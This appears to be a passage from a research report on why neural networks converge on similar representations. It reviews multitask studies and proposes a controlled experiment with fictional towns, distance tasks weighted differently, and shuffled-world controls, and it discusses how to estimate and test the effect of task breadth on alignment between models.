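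Other work in neuroscience examines whether a network that performs several tasks shares anything between them. If it encoded each task separately, adding tasks would not push it towards a common format. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that recurrent networks do reuse parts of their computation across tasks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the 15 cognitive tasks used in this line of research, such as holding an input in memory or responding in the opposite direction, and calls the reused parts structures that several tasks share.

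There is similar evidence from animals. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same patterns of neural activity carried the relevant information in more than one task. Both findings support a step in the argument from breadth to convergence. But the tasks were designed to have components in common, so the sharing could be due to that overlap as much as to the number of tasks. Sharing within one network also does not imply that a second network with other tasks would develop the same parts.

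The table compares the five studies that varied the tasks.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Left confounded with the tasks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Number and choice of geometric tasks | Map, goal family, architecture, total lines processed | Distinct lines, repetition, practice per task, ability to learn crossing | Alignment between models; coordinates recovered by probes |
| Meng and colleagues | Number of tasks; number of related pairs | Type of mathematical object, total training steps | Practice per task, competence, indirect relations between tasks | Probes, transfer, alignment between models with one or four tasks |
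| Seth and colleagues | Layouts, objects and recipe shapes | Rules for combining objects | World and goals, which varied together in the sequence of ten collections | Transfer within one agent |
| Johnston and Fusi | Number of tasks; whether tasks follow the hidden variables | Hidden variables, scrambled inputs | Answers per example, except in one control | Arrangement within one network |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Number of tasks, hidden variables, noise, architecture | Shared space of hidden variables for all tasks | Answers per example | Arrangement within one network |

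## An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of the five studies measured alignment between models while varying both the number of tasks and the structure of the world. The experiment proposed here would do so. It is original to this report but borrows parts from several earlier studies.

### The towns and the tasks

The world consists of 4,000 fictional towns. Each has eight hidden attributes, such as altitude and rainfall, whose values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each town's name is a random four-digit number that doesn't start with zero. (In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, names that started with zero formed their own clusters in the models, perhaps because numerical answers never start with zero.)

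Every task asks how different two towns are, but each task weights the attributes differently. The correct answer to task $k$ for towns $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_k(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{8} w_{ka}\,(z_{ia}-z_{ja})^2},$$

where $z_{ia}$ is attribute $a$ of town $i$ and $w_{ka}$ is the weight that task $k$ gives to that attribute. One task might depend mostly on altitude and another mostly on rainfall. The weights are random draws from one distribution, so no task is harder than another on average, and the supply of tasks is unlimited.

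The answers to a single task determine the whole layout of the towns, except for any shift, rotation, reflection or stretch. A model with one task therefore has enough information about the world, so if a shared world is sufficient for convergence, single-task models should already be similar. The weights should vary widely so that alignment has room to rise as tasks are added. If their standard deviation equals their mean, and each model stretches its layout to suit the average of its tasks, alignment would be about 0.5 with one task and 0.9 with eight.

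All models are transformers of the same size, with a separate output head for each task. They read pairs of town names from a list that the laboratory makes before training, and every model gets the pairs in the same order. The models differ only in their initial weights and in which answers count towards the loss. After training, the laboratory records the activations at the last digit of the first name. The model has not read the second name at that point, so each town has exactly one representation. The main score is debiased CKA at a layer chosen in advance, with nearest neighbours and linear probes as supplements.

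*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), the study with relabelled images mentioned earlier, is the closest precedent for keeping the inputs identical. Its images combined a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest level of overlap, one model classified shapes and the other digits. At the next level, each model classified two attributes, one of them shared, and at the highest level both classified all three. CKA rose with the number of attributes each model classified, but so did the overlap between the two models' tasks. In the experiment with towns, the two models in a pair never share a task, however many each has.

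### Three worlds

The laboratory creates three worlds by changing which attributes belong to which name. This is what two models might learn about the same town:

| World | Town 4827 for model A | Town 4827 for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | High and dry in every task | High and dry in every task |
| Reshuffled | High and dry in every task | Low and wet in every task |
| Structureless | High and dry in one task, low and wet in another | A different mixture |

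In the reshuffled world, the laboratory reassigns the attributes at random among model B's towns. Each model can still learn a single layout that works for all its tasks, but the two models' layouts conflict. In the structureless world, the laboratory reshuffles the towns separately for every task, so no layout works for more than one task. When each model has only one task, the two worlds are the same, so one set of models can serve as the control for both.

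Any single task is equally hard in all three worlds. This avoids a problem with an earlier kind of control. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label to measure how well a probe could do by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such tasks are fairly trivial and don't resemble natural language, since a look-up table with no learned parameters can solve them. In the structureless world, each task still has a layout that a model must discover and use to answer questions about new pairs.

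The reshuffled world shows how much alignment comes from the names, the architecture and the general form of the tasks. This control preserves any similarity due to names, unlike the calibration by Gröger and colleagues. The laboratory can check the role of names by matching the two models' towns by attributes rather than by name. Alignment should then return roughly to its level in the shared world. If it stays well below that level, the names contributed to alignment in the shared world.

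The structureless world tests whether adding tasks raises alignment when nothing links the tasks. With a debiased score it probably doesn't, because the two models share no knowledge about any town. But a rise would reveal either a fault in the measure or an effect of the learner, so the control is worth including.

Researchers could also create intermediate worlds. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a synthetic world in which several tasks overlap to different degrees while their answers look as different as possible. In the town experiment, one could reshuffle 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the towns for each task. If extra tasks raise alignment by revealing structure, their effect should shrink as the reshuffled share grows.

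### Matching the amount of training

Suppose the list contains 2 million distinct pairs of towns and every model reads it four times, so each model gets 8 million prompts. There are two reasonable ways to add tasks. The split rule divides the pairs among a model's tasks, so each prompt has one scored answer. The full rule scores all of the model's tasks on every pair. In the table, a question is a pair of towns combined with a task, and all quantities except the number of tasks are in millions.

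| Rule | Tasks | Answers in total | Answers per task | Distinct questions in total | Distinct questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Split | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Split | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Full | 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Full | 4 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

No rule can keep all of these quantities constant. The total number of answers is the number of tasks times the answers per task, so adding tasks must change the total, the answers per task, or both. The same is true of distinct questions.

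Every row has the same number of training steps, but under the full rule each step includes more answers. The laboratory can average the loss over a model's answers to keep the steps from getting larger. With four tasks, each task then has only a quarter of the influence on a step that a single task would have, so even the full rule doesn't match exposure perfectly.

The split rule gives models with more tasks less practice at each one, and the full rule gives them more answers about each town. A result should count as an effect of breadth only if it appears under both rules. The split rule still provides enough information about each town. With eight tasks, it allows about 125 questions per task for each town, which has only eight unknown attributes.

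If more data always raised alignment, the two rules would bias the result in opposite directions. However, Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that more data can also lower it. They trained identical networks on separate samples of noisy data. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn:

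$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha\,s}{s + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, & \alpha < 1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{s}{s + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}}, & \alpha > 1,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per input dimension and $s$ is the ratio of signal to noise. If $s = 5$, the correlation is 0.36 at $\alpha = 0.5$, falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and is 0.83 at $\alpha = 2$. The low point comes where the network has just enough freedom to fit its examples exactly, noise included.

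The dip in the formula disappears without noise, which is a reason to give the models exact answers about the towns. Real networks may not follow the formula closely, so the laboratory should also train single-task models on 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 million distinct pairs. This would show how alignment depends on the amount of data when the number of tasks is fixed.

### Equal performance

The effect should also hold between models that are equally good at their tasks. The laboratory can save each model regularly during training and compare the first saved version of each whose error on every task is below a fixed limit.

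This comparison should supplement the others rather than replace them. Umar and Laio found that networks with the same error on new data could differ in alignment, depending on how noisy their training data had been. In some cases, the better-performing group of networks was less aligned. Equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee that the models learned under comparable conditions.

A pilot should first confirm that models can learn a single task on its own, which models in Park's study could not do with the crossing task. It should also establish how large a network must be to learn the structureless world, where a model with eight tasks has to learn 64 attributes per town instead of eight. All models in the main experiment should be that size.

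### The main estimate

The main estimate is the gain from breadth in the shared world minus the gain in the reshuffled world. If $A(K)$ is the alignment between two models with $K$ tasks each,

$$\Delta = \left[A_{\text{shared}}(8) - A_{\text{shared}}(1)\right] - \left[A_{\text{reshuffled}}(8) - A_{\text{reshuffled}}(1)\right].$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| World | One task | Eight tasks | Gain |
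|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Reshuffled | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

$$\Delta = (0.80 - 0.40) - (0.20 - 0.10) = 0.30$$

Without the control, one would credit breadth with a gain of 0.40, although a quarter of it occurs even when the two models learn about conflicting worlds. Comparing the two worlds only at eight tasks would also be misleading, because half of the 0.60 difference there is already present with one task.

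Hewitt and Liang similarly subtracted probes' accuracy on random labels from their accuracy on parts of speech. A linear probe and a more powerful one both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy, but they scored 71 and 93 per cent on the random labels. The differences were 26 and 4.5 percentage points, so much of the more powerful probe's accuracy could have come from memorising words.

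$\Delta$ measures how much the effect of breadth depends on a shared world, so it does not divide the credit for convergence between goals and the world. Its sign can also depend on the scale used for alignment. If alignment rose from 0.50 to 0.70 in the shared world and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the reshuffled one, $\Delta$ would be 0.10 on the original scale but −0.36 in log-odds. The sign can differ in this way only if alignment also rises in the reshuffled world, so the laboratory should choose a score that changes as little as possible with breadth in that world.

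### Separating number, separating power and goal family

Three additional comparisons would help to show which aspect of breadth is responsible for a gain.

Researchers can add tasks without increasing their separating power by giving all of a model's tasks the same weights. One task might be to compute the weighted distance between two towns, another its square and another its logarithm, so that any one answer determines the others. If the number of tasks matters in itself, alignment should still rise.

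The laboratory can also do the opposite, giving every model one task and varying whether one, two, four or all eight attributes have nonzero weights. It would choose the attributes at random for each model. If separating power matters, alignment should rise with the number of weighted attributes, even though the number of tasks doesn't change.

The third comparison uses two goal families. Tasks in one family depend on attributes 1 to 6, and tasks in the other depend on attributes 3 to 8. Two models from different families learn about the same towns and share four of their six attributes. According to the toy model, their alignment should level off at about 0.67 however many tasks they have, while alignment between models from the same family can approach 1.

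None of these comparisons isolates its factor completely:

| Comparison | Factor varied | Other differences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Number of tasks | Practice per task under the split rule, or answers per town under the full rule; variety of weights |
| Tasks with the same weights | Number of tasks, with separating power fixed | Practice per task or answers per town; number of output heads |
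| One task with more attributes | Separating power, with the number of tasks fixed | Difficulty; information about each town; overlap between the two models' attributes |
| Two families | Goal family | Which attributes each model can learn about |
| Structureless world | Whether anything links the tasks | Amount to memorise, which grows with the number of tasks |

When tasks depend on more attributes, they may also be harder, and that difficulty could explain the convergence instead. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 finding that harder tasks make the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across random seeds, even as the weights become more different. The laboratory could test this by making a task harder without changing its separating power, for example by asking for a complicated but steadily increasing function of the distance.

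Replacing the names with descriptions would also distinguish the effect of information from that of separating power. Each description would be a list of 200 numbers mixing all eight attributes, like the scrambled inputs in Johnston and Fusi's experiment. A model whose task depends only on altitude would still receive information about rainfall. If such models became aligned, they would not have needed broad goals. However, similar towns would have similar descriptions, so the laboratory would have to subtract the alignment already present between untrained networks.

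### What each explanation predicts

The laboratory should decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter; the table uses 0.10. In the last column, "no gain" means the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies below 0.10, and "a gain" means the whole interval lies above zero and the estimate is at least 0.10.

| Explanation | Shared world, from one to eight tasks | Reshuffled and structureless worlds | Result that would refute it |
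|---|---|---|---|
| World structure alone | High alignment with one task, no gain | Near zero, no gain | $\Delta$ shows a gain under both rules and at equal performance |
| Breadth revealing structure | A gain under both rules and at equal performance | Near zero, no gain | $\Delta$ shows no gain under one of the rules or at equal performance |
| Breadth alone | A gain | A similar gain in both | No gain in the structureless world |
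| Goal family | A gain, but a lower limit for models from different families | Near zero, no gain | Models from different families become as aligned as models from the same family |
| Data coverage | A gain under the full rule only | Near zero, no gain | A gain under the split rule, or no gain for single-task models with more distinct pairs |
| Capability | A gain only where performance also improves | Near zero, no gain | The gain remains at equal performance |

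Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, breadth could reveal structure within a goal family while the family limits how far two models can converge. A single result could also refute several explanations. If alignment were low in the shared world with one task and stayed low with eight, neither the shared world nor breadth would be enough to produce convergence in this setting.

Suppose instead that $\Delta$ is large under both rules. If alignment also rises when one task depends on more attributes, but not when a model has several tasks with the same weights, separating power is a better explanation than the number of tasks. If neither change raises alignment, the likely explanation is the variety of weights, because training a model on several differently weighted tasks is less likely to stretch its layout to suit any one of them.

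### Pairs of models are not independent

A small number of models can produce a misleadingly large number of scores. Park's seven tasks give 21 possible models with two tasks each, and 105 pairs of these models have no task in common. Each model belongs to ten of these pairs, so every pair shares a model with 18 others, and one unusual model can change ten scores.

In the extreme case, a pair's score is the sum of a contribution from each of its two models. The average of the 105 scores is then only as precise as the average of 10.5 independent pairs, the number that 21 models would form if each were used once. It may be even less precise in practice, because each task occurs in six models and all the models learn about the same map.

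Social scientists have the same problem with data about pairs of countries. A change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others, so one event changes many pairs. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) proposes a standard error that allows for correlations between pairs that share a member. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored these correlations grossly understated the uncertainty, while the proposed standard error was reliable with about 50 to 100 units. But it assumes that pairs without a common member are independent, which would not be true of the 105 pairs, since models in different pairs can have a task in common.

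It is simpler to repeat the whole experiment with new towns, tasks and initial weights each time. Each repetition provides one independent value of $\Delta$, and the laboratory can calculate an ordinary confidence interval from these values. One repetition requires 18 models under one rule and 33 under both, because some models can serve in more than one comparison.

The experiment would need to vary more than the random seeds. Li, Vu and colleagues trained ten pairs of models with different seeds for each dataset. In the experiment with relabelled images, this makes the estimates for shape, digit and colour more precise but doesn't show whether other attributes would give similar results. Meng and colleagues went further in their main permutation experiment by combining each of three seeds with a different division of the properties into two groups. But with only three repetitions, a two-sided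 sign test can't give a p-value below 0.25, even if all three results point the same way.

In their comparison of models with four tasks, the effect of related tasks on CKA had a standard deviation of 0.21. If $\Delta$ varied as much, 20 repetitions would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.10, and 40 would give about ±0.07. Forty repetitions under both rules would take 1,320 models, which is feasible for networks as small as Park's, with a width of 128. A pilot could give a better estimate of the variation.

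### Whether the result would apply to large models

The results of an experiment with 4,000 fictional towns might not apply to large models trained on human data, although we can sometimes use small systems to predict the behaviour of more complicated ones. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in alignment in their linear network, in a nonlinear network and in an image classifier trained on real photographs. But all three networks were small, and convergence in large models could have other causes.

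The laboratory could repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes. If $\Delta$ shrank steadily as the networks grew, it would be unwise to assume that breadth matters much in the largest models. If $\Delta$ stayed constant or grew, that assumption would be more reasonable, though still an extrapolation.

The next step could be to take two separately trained language models that have already learned from ordinary text and continue their training on questions about the fictional towns, computing the loss only on the answers. The models would probably already represent the names somewhat similarly, and the reshuffled world would provide an estimate of how much of their alignment comes from this. The experiment would show what breadth can do under known conditions, but not how much of the convergence between existing models is due to breadth.

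### Whether the tasks already contain the structure

One could also object that the designer decides the result by choosing the tasks. Every task about the towns is a function of the same eight attributes, so models given more tasks were arguably bound to converge on those attributes.

The choice of tasks makes some convergence likely, but it doesn't determine whether breadth is necessary. A single task contains enough information to work out the layout, so the shared world could be enough to produce convergence. The structureless world uses the same formulas as the shared one, so if the formulas alone produced convergence, it would appear there too.

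The laboratory could reduce the designer's influence further by using tasks that other people chose for other purposes. Meng and colleagues defend their mathematical tasks this way, arguing that tasks in some other synthetic settings are arbitrary, whereas properties such as divisibility are central to how people understand numbers. But people may find these properties interesting because they capture the structure of numbers, so using such tasks doesn't remove the problem entirely.

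Every experiment must choose a family of goals, so the laboratory can only vary the family and report $\Delta$ separately for each one. For example, it could include tasks whose answers change abruptly between almost identical towns. If $\Delta$ were large for weighted distances and near zero for these irregular tasks, it would be wrong to attribute the convergence to breadth in general.
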